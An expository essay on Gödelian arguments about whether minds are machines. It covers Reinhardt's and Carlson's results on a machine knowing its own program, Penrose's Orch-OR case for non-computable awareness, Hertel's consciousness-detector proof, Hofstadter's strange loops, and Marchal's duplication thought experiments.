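The knower also knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic, and knows that all of these principles hold. "Know" is a technical term here for what an idealised mind can prove, and nothing in the axioms implies that the knower is conscious. The idealisation is extreme, because most truths of logic have more symbols than the observable universe has particles. Koellner accepts it as a concession to opponents of mechanism. If they cannot show that such a powerful knower differs from every program, they will not be able to show it for a weaker one.

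Löb's theorem does not prevent the knower from knowing "if I know A, then A" for every A, because nothing yet connects "I know" with the output of a particular program. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (Alexander, 2011) describes a simple machine that knows its own truthfulness in this sense. It prints everything that follows from axioms much like those above. If "I know A" means that the machine prints A, then everything it prints is true, including the statements that its knowledge is true.

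### Knowing that one is some program

Reinhardt distinguished three versions of mechanism. In the formulas, Fₑ is the list of sentences that program number e prints, ∃e means "there is a program e such that", and K = Fₑ means that program e prints exactly the sentences of arithmetic that the knower knows.

| Thesis | Formula | In words | Compatible with the axioms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | ∃e (K = Fₑ) | Some program matches me. | Yes (Reinhardt) |
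| Strong | K ∃e (K = Fₑ) | I know that some program matches me. | Yes (Carlson) |
| Super strong | ∃e K (K = Fₑ) | There is a particular program that I know matches me. | No (Reinhardt) |

The strong and super strong theses differ only in the order of "I know" and "there is". A man with amnesia may know that he has a name, because everyone he has heard of has one. It does not follow that there is a name he knows to be his. The reverse inference is sound, since if he knows that his name is Henry, he knows that he has a name.

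Reinhardt proved in 1985 that the super strong thesis contradicts the axioms. Alexander gives a short version of the proof. Suppose I know I am program e. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence D for which arithmetic proves "D if and only if program e never prints D".

1. I am program e, so I know D exactly when program e prints D.
2. By the equivalence for D, I know D exactly when D is false.
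3. Suppose that D is false. By line 2, I know D. But whatever I know is true, so D is true. D therefore cannot be false.
4. This proves D from arithmetic, the fact that I am program e, and the principle that whatever I know is true. I know all of these, so I know D.
5. By line 2, D is false, which contradicts line 3.

Once I know that my program is e, I can translate "I know A" into the arithmetical statement "program e prints A". The diagonal lemma applies to that statement, which brings back the contradiction that Reinhardt's language had prevented.

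Someone who knows only that there is some program cannot make such a translation. Reinhardt conjectured that this lesser knowledge was consistent with the axioms, and Timothy Carlson proved it in 2000. Carlson's proof is much harder than Reinhardt's and relies on deep theorems about the structure of the ordinals. It shows that a truthful knower could be a machine, know that it is a machine and know that everything it knows is true, without knowing which machine it is.

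The formulas in the table are abbreviations. K applies to one sentence at a time, so epistemic arithmetic cannot directly express "everything I know". Reinhardt therefore stated his theses separately for each property of numbers. For the property "program number x runs forever", the strong thesis is that I know that some program lists exactly the numbers x for which I know that program x runs forever. Koellner uses a larger system, EAT, which adds a truth predicate and Tarski's rules for it, so he can state each thesis as a single sentence.

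### A machine that knows its own program

Line 4 of Reinhardt's proof requires the knower to know that whatever it knows is true. Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, dropped this requirement but still required the machine's knowledge to be true. He then constructed a machine that knows exactly which program it is.

For each number n, there is a theory that contains arithmetic, the principles of knowledge other than truthfulness, and the statement that the things I know are exactly the things program n prints. The theory also states that I know all of this. A program can list the theory's consequences, and we can compute that program's number from n. Usually program n prints something else, so the theory describes itself incorrectly. But by Kleene's recursion theorem, any mechanical way of turning programs into other programs turns some program into one that prints the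 same things. So for some n, program n prints exactly the consequences of the theory for n.

When "I know A" means that program n prints A, every axiom of this theory is true, and so are their consequences. Everything the machine knows is therefore true, including a correct specification of its own program. Reinhardt's proof shows that it cannot also know that its knowledge is true.

So a truthful knower of this kind can know its own program or its own truthfulness, but not both. Gödel had anticipated this. He told Hao Wang that a theorem-proving computer might be equivalent to mathematical intuition, though he thought this very unlikely. If such a computer exists, he said, either we do not know its exact specification or we do not know that it works correctly.

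In his dissertation, Alexander extended the construction to an infinite sequence of machines. Each machine knows the exact program of every machine in the sequence, including itself, and knows that the machines before it are truthful. The fifth machine can therefore prove that the fourth is consistent, and so that the fourth's Gödel sentence is true. Lucas can do the same for a machine that proves only the theorems of Peano arithmetic. A machine can therefore recognise a truth that another machine misses, provided it knows the other's program and knows that the other is truthful.

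### Koellner's verdict on the disjunction

EAT proves all three of Gödel's claims, including the disjunction. Koellner concludes that Gödel was right, at least in this sense, to call the disjunction mathematically established. But EAT does not prove the disjunction's first half, that no program matches the idealised mind, because Reinhardt showed that the opposite is consistent with EAT. EAT appears to include everything that Lucas and the early Penrose assumed, so to prove the first half, their defenders would have to add a new assumption or use a different framework.

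One obvious candidate is the assumption that an idealised mind can tell whether any given system is consistent, but this assumes the conclusion, as it did in Lucas's case. Koellner shows how strong the assumption is by adding the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem, to Peano arithmetic. The resulting system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true, so anyone who could judge the consistency of every system could settle the hypothesis.

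The axioms do not favour mechanism either. They all remain true if "I know A" means "A is true". On that interpretation, the knower knows every truth of arithmetic, and by Tarski's theorem no program can list all those truths. Koellner found that DTK, the system he used to examine Penrose's second argument, is also neutral, although the disjunction is provable there too.

Koellner also doubts that the idealised mind is a clear enough notion to support the debate about the disjunction. He compares joining the debate to entering Kafka's castle, where one accepts an implausible scenario and then proceeds rationally. According to a review from the Mathematical Association of America, his main difficulty is with idealising the mind without a good model of what is being idealised. If he is right, a proof of the disjunction in EAT may tell us little about human beings, because K may not stand for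 any definite collection of statements.

### Being a program without knowing it

Suppose, though, that the notion is clear enough. The man with amnesia still has a name, and a machine that cannot prove which program it runs still runs that program. Koellner suspects that opponents of mechanism found an informal argument that there is no program I can know to be mine, and wrongly concluded that no program is mine. Reinhardt's axioms imply the first claim, with "know" in his strict sense, but not the second.

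Even a mind that surpassed every machine would share this inability. It could not define exactly what it knew while also knowing that the definition admitted only truths. Reinhardt proved a version of Gödel's claim 2 for any collection of sentences that the language of epistemic arithmetic can define, whether or not a program can list it. Suppose I know, of each sentence, that it is true if it is in the collection. By the diagonal lemma, some sentence D is equivalent to "D is not in the collection". If D were in the collection, it would be true, and so it would not be in the collection. Therefore D is not in the collection, which makes it true. I know all this, so I know a truth that is not in the collection.

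Reinhardt's theorem does not exclude ordinary, fallible knowledge of which program I am. If a neuroscientist scanned my brain, extracted a program and found that it predicted every proof I wrote for the next ten years, I would have excellent evidence that the program was mine. If I also trusted my own reasoning, I could infer that the program was consistent, but this conclusion would be no more certain than the evidence. Because I would not have proved it, the program would not have to print it.

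Even where proof is concerned, a machine is barred from knowing which machine it is only if it also knows its own truthfulness, because Reinhardt's theorem applies only to such a knower. If Chalmers is right that we cannot be certain of our own soundness, we may be like Alexander's machine, and the theorem then gives no reason to think that we cannot know our own program. Marchal makes Benacerraf's conclusion part of his own account of machines, so his account also depends on what he assumes a machine can know about its own truthfulness.

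## From mathematical insight to consciousness

Even if Lucas's argument succeeded, it would show only that no machine can match the mathematical output of an idealised mind. Penrose also wanted a conclusion about experience, so he made the Gödelian argument the first stage of a longer argument.

### Penrose's longer argument

The longer argument goes roughly like this.

1. Mathematicians can see that certain statements are true by a process that no computation can reproduce.
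2. This process is an exercise of understanding.
3. Understanding requires awareness.
4. So awareness depends on something in the brain that no computation can reproduce.
5. The brain obeys the laws of physics.
6. A computer could in principle simulate everything that the known laws of physics allow, apart from pure chance.
7. So awareness depends on physical laws that nobody has discovered yet.

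Penrose relies on the Gödelian argument for step 1, and that argument fails if mathematicians cannot be certain of their own soundness. Chalmers remarks that a reader who rejects the argument has little reason to accept Penrose's claims about physics. But the later steps would have problems even if step 1 were true.

Steps 2 and 3 depend on what "understanding" means. Penrose starts from ordinary usage, in which we would hardly call someone intelligent if they understood nothing, or say they understood something without being aware of it. A review of *Shadows of the Mind* in Plus Magazine points out that the book treats mind, consciousness, thinking and intelligence largely as synonyms. If understanding includes awareness by definition, step 3 is trivial, but step 2 needs evidence that mathematicians reach their results through awareness. Step 2 is easy to accept if understanding is just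 the ability to get new problems right for good reasons, but step 3 then needs evidence.

Step 4 does not follow from the earlier steps. Even if no machine can have a certain ability, a machine may still have something that ability requires. For example, no machine can determine for every program whether it halts, but machines can read programs, which that task requires. To reach step 4, Penrose needs the further premise that awareness is the part of understanding that machines cannot reproduce.

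Chalmers found a related gap in the way Penrose divided up the possible views. Penrose listed four.

- A: carrying out the right computation is enough to evoke awareness.
- B: a computer could simulate the brain's physical action, but the simulation would not be aware.
- C: a computer could not even simulate that action properly.
- D: science cannot explain awareness at all.

Of the four positions Penrose listed on computation and awareness, he chose C, which holds that the brain's physical action evokes awareness but cannot be simulated computationally. Chalmers objected that the list runs together three questions: what it takes to simulate a brain, to evoke awareness, and to explain awareness. One could answer each with computation, with physics that goes beyond computation, or with something beyond physics, which gives 27 possible views. The Gödelian argument bears directly only on simulation,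 so one could consistently hold that no computer can simulate a human being but that a suitable computer would still be aware of something.

### Conscious beings that prove nothing

Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, classify fourteen objections to the idea that a digital computer could be conscious by level and degree of force. They take no side and disagree about the objections' merits. Level 1 objections concern which outputs a system gives for which inputs, level 2 objections concern the algorithm it uses, and level 3 objections concern its physical make-up. An objection of degree 1 challenges the view that computation determines consciousness, but leaves open whether digital computers could be conscious. An objection of degree 2, if correct, would make digital consciousness improbable in practice, and one of degree 3 would make it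 impossible.

They put the Gödelian objection at level 1, degree 3. It concerns inputs and outputs and is meant to exclude conscious computers altogether. They add that anyone who objects at this level has to hold that some problem-solving ability is essential for consciousness and that digital systems lack it. Gödel's theorem could at best support the second of these claims.

The first half seems false if the ability is mathematical insight. A six-month-old baby can feel hunger and pain but cannot prove anything. *On The Computability of Detecting Machine Consciousness* (Hertel, 2023) cites the 2012 Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness, in which neuroscientists and other experts stated that all mammals and birds, and some other animals such as octopuses, have the neurological structures that consciousness requires. Penrose himself attributed minds to human brains and "quite probably certain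 animal brains also".

Penrose could reply that the baby and the dog already have the non-computable process in their brains, and that mathematics is where its effects become provable. This is coherent, and the similarity between human and animal brains gives it some support. However, nothing that babies or dogs do gives us reason to think a computer could not simulate them. The only evidence for the process would come from adult mathematicians, and in them the process might serve mathematical insight and have nothing to do with hunger or pain.

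A mathematical ability that no machine has would not show that machines have no experiences. A machine could lack this ability, which an idealised mathematician has and a dog does not, and still feel something, as a dog does. If actual people had this ability, no digital copy of a person could be accurate, but a machine could still have experiences without being a copy of a person.

The opposite test for Step 2 is a system that does mathematics although we have no independent reason to think it conscious. In July 2025 an AI system from Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. By late 2026, AI systems had moved on from competition problems to research mathematics. This weakens the claim that advanced mathematics needs conscious insight, unless the systems are conscious. Penrose could say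 that they imitate understanding, having learned from proofs that people wrote. But if a system can find difficult proofs without understanding them, then finding difficult proofs is poor evidence of understanding. The success of these systems doesn't show that they experience anything. Nor does it refute the Gödelian argument, which is about everything an idealised mind could ever prove. A machine might prove theorems that no human mathematician has managed to prove and still be unable to prove its own Gödel sentence.

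### New physics

In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a combination of several states, called a superposition, but a measurement finds it in only one. Physicists disagree about how the several states give way to one. Penrose proposes that a superposition collapses into one state by itself once its states differ enough in their gravitational effects, and that no computation could reproduce the outcome. The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this happens in microtubules, which are protein tubes that help give cells their shape. Their joint theory, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch-OR), holds that awareness arises from these collapses, which processes in the cell organise, or "orchestrate".

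Penrose needs wave function collapse to be non-computable, which is not part of any established theory. Ordinary quantum computation in the brain would not be enough, because a Turing machine can simulate it, though this may take an enormous amount of time. A brain that was a quantum computer would therefore still be a machine in the relevant sense. Campero and colleagues place quantum objections at level 3 and say their force depends on whether quantum computation counts as digital. If it does, the objection has degree 1 and leaves digital consciousness possible. So Penrose's theory of the brain may be a weaker objection to conscious computers than the Gödelian argument he used to motivate it.

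Step 6 is also less secure than it looks. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that some differential equations have solutions that no digital computer can calculate exactly. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that consciousness depends on a chaotic interplay of brain, body and environment, which digital computers can only approximate. If they are right, the brain might do something non-computable under laws that physicists already know. Campero and colleagues say it is still unknown whether brains compute anything that digital computers cannot, and whether consciousness would need such computation.

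Several reviewers in *Psyche* attacked the physics. Stanley Klein thought quantum effects would be hard to find in nerve cells because the brain is warm and its proteins can vibrate in an enormous number of ways. He also noted that Penrose accepts that nerve cells fire in the classical way, and never describes a change in the connections between them that only quantum mechanics could cause. Bernard Baars objected that nobody has derived even a chair or a flower from quantum mechanics, let alone a nervous system with 100 billion cells. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tim Maudlin doubted that the Gödelian argument, even if sound, has any connection with Penrose's views on consciousness and physics.

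The objection that the brain is too warm for quantum effects is not decisive. Azarian mentions in *The Mind Is More Than A Machine* that birds, whose bodies are also warm and wet, may navigate using quantum entanglement. That makes quantum effects in nerve cells less far-fetched, but it isn't evidence that they occur or that they have anything to do with awareness.

Penrose did not think his physics depended wholly on Gödel. In his reply to the reviewers, he wrote that he had strong motives for it "from other directions". For instance, he wrote in a review of a book by Chalmers that quantum theory needs a change as revolutionary as Einstein's replacement of Newton's theory of gravity. This is a respectable view about physics, but without the Gödelian argument it gives no particular reason to look for the new physics in the brain.

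Chalmers's own objection would stand even if experiments confirmed every physical claim in Orch-OR. Penrose finds it hard to see how merely carrying out a computation could produce an inner life, and Chalmers asks why quantum processes in microtubules should do any better. An account of either is a third-person description of something happening in a system. Penrose's proposal might explain behaviour that no computer could produce, if there is any, but it leaves the existence of experience as puzzling as before.

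### A recent restatement

In *Machine Consciousness as Pseudoscience*, Garrido-Merchán (2024) uses Gödel's theorems as part of a general case against conscious machines. He defines consciousness as the observer who witnesses experiences, rather than the experiences themselves or the sense of being a particular person. His main argument is that Turing machines can run only algorithms and awareness is not an algorithm, so no Turing machine can have it.

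Mechanists generally claim that running a suitable algorithm would produce awareness, not that awareness is itself an algorithm. A game of chess is an event rather than an algorithm, but two computers can play one by running algorithms. Garrido-Merchán also says that awareness is neither a state nor a function from inputs to outputs. A mechanist would dispute this, and Garrido-Merchán assumes it in his account of the observer rather than arguing for it.

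He then uses Gödel to suggest that we cannot prove mathematically that subjective experience exists, because every formal system leaves some truths unproved. But Gödel's theorem supplies unprovable sentences of arithmetic and has no bearing on whether we can prove a given fact about minds. He also argues that human mathematicians understand and accept the incompleteness theorems themselves, which suggests that they transcend any formal system. This argument is weaker than Lucas's, because Lucas appealed to the Gödel sentence, which a consistent system cannot prove. Formal systems can prove the theorem itself, which is only that a consistent system has such a sentence, and proof assistants have checked the proof several times.

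Garrido-Merchán argues more convincingly that we cannot measure consciousness from outside, and that brain signals may correlate with it without our being able to tell what causes what. He concludes that theories of machine consciousness are pseudoscience, as is Orch-OR, although he finds such speculation useful. But if he is right about measurement, no experiment could show that machines lack consciousness either. That would be a reason to leave the question open, yet he calls conscious machines a myth.

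### Can a program detect consciousness?

Even if machines can be conscious, there might be no program that could tell which ones are. Hertel proves a limited version of this claim in a draft paper. He assumes that some computations are conscious and others are not, that ordinary software such as a word processor is not, and that a simulation of a conscious computation is itself conscious. He defines a detector as a program that, given any program and any input, always answers correctly whether running that program on that input would involve consciousness at any point. He shows that no program incapable of consciousness can be a detector.

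The proof resembles Turing's proof that the halting problem is undecidable. Let C be a detector that is never conscious, and let X be a short program that is conscious. Let D be a program that takes the text of any program and uses C to test whether that program would be conscious when run on its own text. D stops if C outputs yes and runs X if C outputs no. Now run D on its own text.

- If C answers that D will be conscious, D stops at once. Nothing conscious has happened, so C was wrong.
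- If C answers that D will not be conscious, D runs X and is conscious, so C was wrong again.

The first case depends on C being unconscious. If C were conscious while it worked, D would be conscious too, and the answer "yes" would be correct. Hertel therefore only conjectures that no detector of any kind is possible. He could not apply Rice's theorem, a standard result about which properties of programs an algorithm can decide, because it covers only properties that depend on what a program computes. Two programs might accept the same inputs even though only one was conscious.

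A different argument supports the conjecture if we also assume that a blind search through proofs is never conscious. A program could search for a proof of some sentence in Peano arithmetic and run X if it finds one. This program would be conscious exactly when the sentence has a proof. A detector, conscious or not, could therefore decide which sentences Peano arithmetic proves, and no program can do that.

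Hertel acknowledges that his proof works for almost any property of a running program, so it doesn't make consciousness especially mysterious. The same proof shows, for example, that no program can tell in every case whether a program will ever print the word "hello", though programmers can tell for most of the programs they meet. The proof also requires the detector to predict runs of unlimited length. Hertel argues that a detector could in principle determine whether a program will be conscious within a given number of steps, by simulating the physics of a computer running it and checking whether the laws governing consciousness apply. We can't build such a detector because we don't know those laws. His proofs also don't rule out a physical instrument that responds to consciousness as a Geiger counter responds to radiation.

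Sharlow, in *Can Machines Have First-Person Properties?*, tries to use incompleteness in favor of machines by showing that an information-processing system can have properties that outside observers cannot discover, as experiences are often said to have. In a slightly simplified version of his example, let T be a theory that includes Peano arithmetic, and let m be the smallest code number of any sentence that T can neither prove nor refute. Call that sentence "sentence m". Suppose a system passes signals through a chain of m parts. Then either it has m parts and sentence m is true, or it has m parts and sentence m is false. Observers who use only the mathematics in T cannot work out which, however closely they examine the system.

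The example is correct, but the fact that the observers cannot discover is about arithmetic. It is the same for every system with a chain of that length, and observers with a stronger theory might determine it without examining the system. Sharlow suggests that people's reports of their experiences can plausibly be read as describing hidden properties of this sort. However, a toothache, unlike sentence m, seems to belong to one person at one time.

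### Can a machine be certain that it is conscious?

Gödel's second theorem implies that a consistent machine cannot prove its own consistency. It does not follow that a machine, unlike each of us, could not be certain of its own consciousness, because the theorem is about one arithmetical sentence and "I am conscious" is not a sentence of arithmetic. A programmer could add "I am conscious" to a machine's axioms, and the machine would then prove it in one line, but the proof would be no evidence that the machine was conscious.

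The inference would work with one more premise, that the machine can prove "if I am conscious, then I am consistent", with consistency expressed in the usual arithmetical way. If the machine also proved that it was conscious, it would prove its own consistency, so by the second theorem it would be inconsistent. So a consistent machine of this kind could never prove that it was conscious. But the extra premise is implausible, because Frege was conscious during the years he worked with an inconsistent system.

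People who say they are certain of being conscious usually mean that having an experience is enough to make them sure of it, not that they have a proof. If certainty requires experience, a machine that had experiences might be certain in the same way, but a machine without them could not be, whatever it printed. Gödel's incompleteness theorems do not help us decide whether a machine has experiences.

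### Hofstadter's opposite inference

Douglas Hofstadter drew nearly the opposite conclusion from Gödel's work in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), ten years before Penrose's first book on the subject. Penrose focused on the sentence that the system cannot prove, while Hofstadter was more interested in how that sentence refers to itself. Gödel's coding lets a system of meaningless symbols contain statements about its own statements, and Hofstadter thought that a self arises in a similar way. On his account, a brain contains patterns that represent the world, some of these come to represent the brain's own activity, and the resulting loop is what we call "I". In a passage that Azarian quotes, he says that a new "I" arises whenever there is such a loop, and only then, whether in a brain or in "any other substrate". On this view, a computer with the right kind of loop would have a self.

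Gödel's kind of self-reference is too common to be what a self consists of, since even Robinson arithmetic allows it. Hofstadter adds that the self-referential loop in a brain has effects of its own, and that richer loops make for more conscious selves. These are claims about how brains work, and the theorem does not support them. It shows only that something made of parts that follow simple rules can represent itself, which removes one reason for thinking that machines could not have selves.

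Azarian finds support for Hofstadter in neuroscience. The cerebellum has more nerve cells than any other part of the brain but does not seem to produce experience, and signals pass through it almost entirely in one direction. Elsewhere in the brain, signals run back and forth in loops, and consciousness fades when the loops stop. But a system can work by feedback without representing itself, as a thermostat does. Integrated information theory, which Azarian cites, also fits badly with Hofstadter's "any other substrate". It ties consciousness to the physical pattern of cause and effect in a system, and some of its proponents conclude that digital computers cannot be conscious, whatever loops their programs contain.

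## The copying experiment and first-person indeterminacy

Bruno Marchal begins his copying argument by assuming that a suitable computer could have a person's experiences, which Penrose rejects. Mechanism here therefore means the thesis about experience, in the strong form called computationalism. In his memoir *The Amoeba's Secret*, Marchal (2023) traces the argument to 1963, when he was eight and asked whether an amoeba survives when it divides in two.

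### The standing of Marchal's work

Marchal set out the argument at length in his doctoral thesis in computer science, *Calculabilité, Physique et Cognition*, defended at the University of Lille in 1998. According to his profile at ULB, his university in Brussels (*Bruno Marchal*), the thesis won a research prize from the newspaper *Le Monde*. He had earlier written a much longer thesis in Brussels. When he put it online, he remarked in *Conscience et Mecanisme* (Marchal, 2004) that he had never defended it and that nobody had attacked it either.

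Marchal has published little of this work in refereed journals. His list of publications, which ends in 2007, includes three journal articles on the subject, from 1990, 2001 and 2005. Much of the rest are conference papers, and the 2004 paper was an invited talk at a conference for system administrators and network engineers. Most of the discussion has taken place on the Everything list, an internet mailing list about theories in which all possible worlds exist.

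The most accessible outside accounts come from people close to the work. Jean-Paul Delahaye, a computer scientist at Lille, described it in the magazine Pour la Science (1998). He blamed its neglect on the barriers between academic disciplines, and admitted that few people who had made the effort to read or hear Marchal had managed to follow him. *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (Standish, 2018) summarizes the argument sympathetically, but Standish had discussed it with Marchal on the Everything list and was one of the translators of the memoir. Marchal writes that numerous people have independently verified his proof. There is little published criticism to check that claim against, so readers have to judge the argument by its steps.

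### Three assumptions

The argument starts from the three assumptions that Marchal calls "comp".

1. There is a substitution level, at which a correct digital replacement of my parts would make no difference that I could notice.
2. Church's thesis holds.
3. Statements of arithmetic, including the statement that a given program halts, are true or false independently of us and of the physical universe.

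The third assumption is weaker than it may sound. Marchal distinguishes it from the view that only numbers exist, which he does not assume.

The copying steps depend almost entirely on the first assumption. Church's thesis gives "digital" a definite meaning, since the kind of computer running the copy makes no difference. The truth of arithmetic matters only later, when Marchal asks whether the copies need a physical computer.

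Taken literally, the 2004 wording of the first assumption is too weak, because a patient who dies under the anaesthetic doesn't notice any change either. In the memoir, Marchal states explicitly that the patient survives, in the everyday sense of the word. In talks, he drops a pencil on the desk and asks the audience whether they have survived. He then asks the same about an artificial heart, and eventually about an artificial brain.

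Listeners often object that if a surgeon put someone else's brain into their skull, the other person would survive and they would not. Marchal agrees, and says that the surgeon would have made the replacement at the wrong level. Replacing a chapter of Proust with a chapter of *Alice in Wonderland* changes the book, but replacing each letter of the chapter with an identical one does not. The patient cannot verify that the doctor has chosen the right level, so agreeing to the operation is a bet. In the thought experiments, Marchal supposes that the doctor has bet correctly.

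### Teleportation and delay

In step 1 of the 2004 paper, a machine in Brussels scans the traveller's body in enough detail to copy it, then destroys it. The operators send the description to Helsinki by radio or post, and a machine there builds a new body from local organic material. A person who would survive having their brain replaced with a digital one in a hospital should also survive this, since the assumption concerns the description's accuracy, not where it is used. If we think of the traveller as a set of beliefs, the journey adds one more, "I have arrived in Helsinki". Marchal calls the larger set a consistent extension of the old one.

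In step 2, the machine in Helsinki stores the description for a year before rebuilding the traveller in a box with no windows or other clues to the date. An outside observer records that the journey took a year. The traveller's diary, which is destroyed and rebuilt along with the traveller, contains no trace of the delay. The diary's first-person account and the observer's third-person account agreed in step 1, apart from their pronouns, but they now differ about how long the journey took.

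### Washington and Moscow

The machine in Brussels reads the traveller and produces a finite string of symbols. In step 3, the operators send this string to both Washington and Moscow, and the traveller is rebuilt in each city. The argument from the traveller's side uses a premise that Marchal makes explicit in the memoir.

1. If only the Washington machine were working, I would survive and find myself in Washington.
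2. Whether I survive in Washington does not depend on what happens in Moscow. So I survive in Washington even when both machines are working.
3. By the same reasoning, I survive in Moscow.
4. One diary will record Washington and the other Moscow. Neither will record both.
5. Nothing about me in Brussels favours one city over the other.
6. So I cannot predict with certainty which city I will find recorded in my diary.

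The premise in line 2 comes from what Marchal calls 3-locality, the assumption that two computations can run far enough apart not to interfere with each other. He says everyone who uses a computer takes this for granted. But line 2 applies the assumption to survival as well as to computation.

Marchal calls this inability to predict 1-indeterminacy. The traveller may know exactly what both machines will do, and an outside observer can predict the contents of both diaries. If a friend asks where to phone, the traveller can correctly answer "Washington and Moscow", but that describes the outcome from the outside. Afterwards, each copy knows of the other only by inference or by telephone.

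Standish writes that even an omniscient god could not know what the traveller will experience next. He adds that the question is ill-posed, because it asks which future self is the real one. Philosophers disagree about whether this leaves the traveller anything to be uncertain about.

Marchal assigns each city a probability of ½ because the traveller would notice no difference if the two cities changed places. He does this mainly for convenience. The later argument requires only some way of measuring the uncertainty, which need not be a probability in the usual sense.

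### Unequal delays and a surviving original

In step 4, the traveller is rebuilt at once in Washington and a year later in Moscow. As in step 2, the delay leaves no trace in the Moscow diary when the box opens, so the two diaries are the same as in step 3. Marchal concludes that whatever odds were right in step 3 must also be right in step 4, so the traveller can't be certain of ending up in Washington just because nobody exists in Moscow for the first year.

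In step 5, the machine in Brussels scans the traveller without destroying the original, and a machine in Amsterdam builds a copy. Marchal treats being left alone as equivalent to being destroyed and rebuilt on the spot with no delay, so step 5 is a duplication with unequal delays, like step 4. If the probability was ½ in step 4, the person stepping into the scanner also has a probability of ½ of finding themselves in Amsterdam.

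Marchal admits this is counterintuitive. The machine has only taken a very precise picture, and people are not normally afraid of pictures of themselves. The picture might stay in a drawer for decades before anyone used it.

Suppose the traveller was certain of staying in Brussels. The copy in Amsterdam will remember being certain and see that the prediction was wrong. But the person still in Brussels will find it correct, and nothing the copy says over the telephone has to change that person's mind. Marchal concludes that none of these experiments could prove computationalism, even to someone who had been through them.

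### Ten duplications

Marchal suggests that repeating the experiment would let us interpret the probabilities as frequencies. Suppose both copies fly back to Brussels after step 3 and go through the machine again, and every copy keeps doing this until it has made ten trips. There are two diaries after the first trip, four after the second and 1,024 after the tenth. Each of these 1,024 diaries contains a different sequence of ten cities.

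| Trips to Washington in the diary | Number of diaries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 252 | 24.6% |
| 4 or 6 | 420 | 41.0% |
| 3 or 7 | 240 | 23.4% |
| 2 or 8 | 90 | 8.8% |
| 1 or 9 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 0 or 10 | 2 | 0.2% |

In 672 of the diaries, or 65.6%, the traveller went to Washington four, five or six times. One diary records Washington every time, and its owner might reasonably conclude that the machine always sends people there. Such diaries become rarer as the trips continue. After 100 trips, about 96% of the diaries record between 40 and 60 visits to Washington.

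Suppose the traveller writes a prediction in the diary before each trip, following any definite rule, such as "always Washington" or "whichever city I didn't see last time". Each trip produces one copy for whom the prediction was right and one for whom it was wrong. Whatever the rule, 252 of the 1,024 diaries contain exactly five correct predictions, and one contains ten. No rule does better than any other, even one based on complete knowledge of the machines. In this precise sense, the traveller cannot predict the next entry, and this doesn't depend on any view about personal identity.

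The table counts diaries, so its percentages can be read as probabilities only if every diary is given the same weight. This can lead to strange results. Pour la Science uses the Moon and Mars as destinations, then imagines a third machine, on Saturn, that secretly intercepts the signal and builds another copy. The odds seem to change from one in two to one in three because of a machine the traveller knows nothing about. Marchal accepts that the traveller's expectations depend on distant events in this way, though he holds that survival in one place does not.

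Delahaye also imagines a machine that stores the signal and builds a new copy every hour, forever. The copies cannot all be equally probable. If each had the same probability above zero, the total would exceed 1, and if each had probability zero, the total would be zero. Delahaye concludes that no theory of probability seems to fit. This goes slightly too far, because unequal probabilities such as ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on do add up to 1, but the experiment gives no basis for choosing which unequal probabilities to use.

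In a 2000 post to the Everything list, Marchal described an apparent weakness in his argument. A computer rebuilds the traveller in ten simulated rooms, one in Washington and nine in Moscow, and the nine Moscow simulations are identical. Counting copies gives odds of nine to one for Moscow. But the nine Moscow diaries are identical too, so if only the contents of the diaries matter, there are two possible outcomes and the odds seem to be even. In the original case, with one copy in each city, both ways of counting give ½. Marchal didn't think the problem defeated his argument, but he thought it left almost no hope of finding the probabilities by intuition. This was one of his reasons for looking for them in mathematical logic instead, as he had already begun to do in his Lille thesis.

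### Chaos, quantum chance and Everett

Marchal distinguishes 1-indeterminacy from chaos. In a chaotic system such as the weather, forecasts fail because nobody can measure the starting conditions exactly, and tiny differences in them grow into large ones. If the system is deterministic, exact data and unlimited computing power would remove the problem. The traveller in Brussels may already have exact data about everything and still cannot predict what he will experience after being copied.

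Quantum chance is a closer comparison. According to standard quantum mechanics, nothing earlier determines when a radioactive atom will decay. Some physicists have proposed hidden variables, which are further facts that would determine the result. Pour la Science points out that no such theory could remove the traveller's uncertainty. In the copying experiment, the outside description is already complete and deterministic, and there is no further event for a hidden variable to determine.

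Hugh Everett's 1957 version of quantum mechanics is even more similar. In the usual formulation, the wave that describes a system develops deterministically according to Schrödinger's equation until somebody makes a measurement, when it collapses at random to a single result. Everett removed the collapse and applied the equation to the observer as well, treating the observer as a machine with a memory. Suppose an electron can pass through either of two holes. After the observer looks, the wave describes one observer who remembers seeing the electron at the first hole and another who remembers seeing it at the second. The process is deterministic, but each observer remembers a single result that nobody could have predicted.

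This has the same structure as the Washington and Moscow case, with memories in place of diaries. Marchal argues that if Everett is right, quantum indeterminacy is a special case of 1-indeterminacy, because quantum mechanics then describes observers as machines that multiply. He also considers a device that duplicates a whole population together. The people in each copied group see the same results, so they can compare them and settle bets, and the outcome looks to them like an ordinary chance event in the outside world.

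The copying experiment resembles Everett's theory only up to a point. In quantum mechanics the probability of a result is the square of the wave's amplitude, so two possible results may have probabilities of 90% and 10%. Counting one observer for each result would always give 50% for each. Everett's theory therefore needs a justification for using the squared amplitudes, and the copying experiment does not provide one. The experiment is also not evidence that Everett is right, although it does show that a deterministic process can produce apparent chance by multiplying the observers.

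### Is the copy someone else?

Many people would refuse to travel even in step 1, because they think the machine would kill them and build someone else who remembered their life. Delahaye tells a story about a Mr Martin, who by 2098 has artificial arms, legs, heart and skin. Doctors then replace his brain with a computer, and he goes home to his family. The hospital later discovers that a laboratory worker made a mistake and his original brain was healthy. A doctor puts it into another artificial body exactly like the first, and this second Mr Martin also goes home, where he meets his double.

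Anyone who says that the man with the brain is the real Mr Martin, and the man with the computer an impostor, must reject Marchal's first assumption. The man with the computer was presumably also an impostor before the hospital discovered its mistake, in which case Mr Martin should have refused the operation. Rejecting the assumption also means rejecting the claim that the traveller survives in either city, but it does not reveal a fault in the steps that follow from the assumption.

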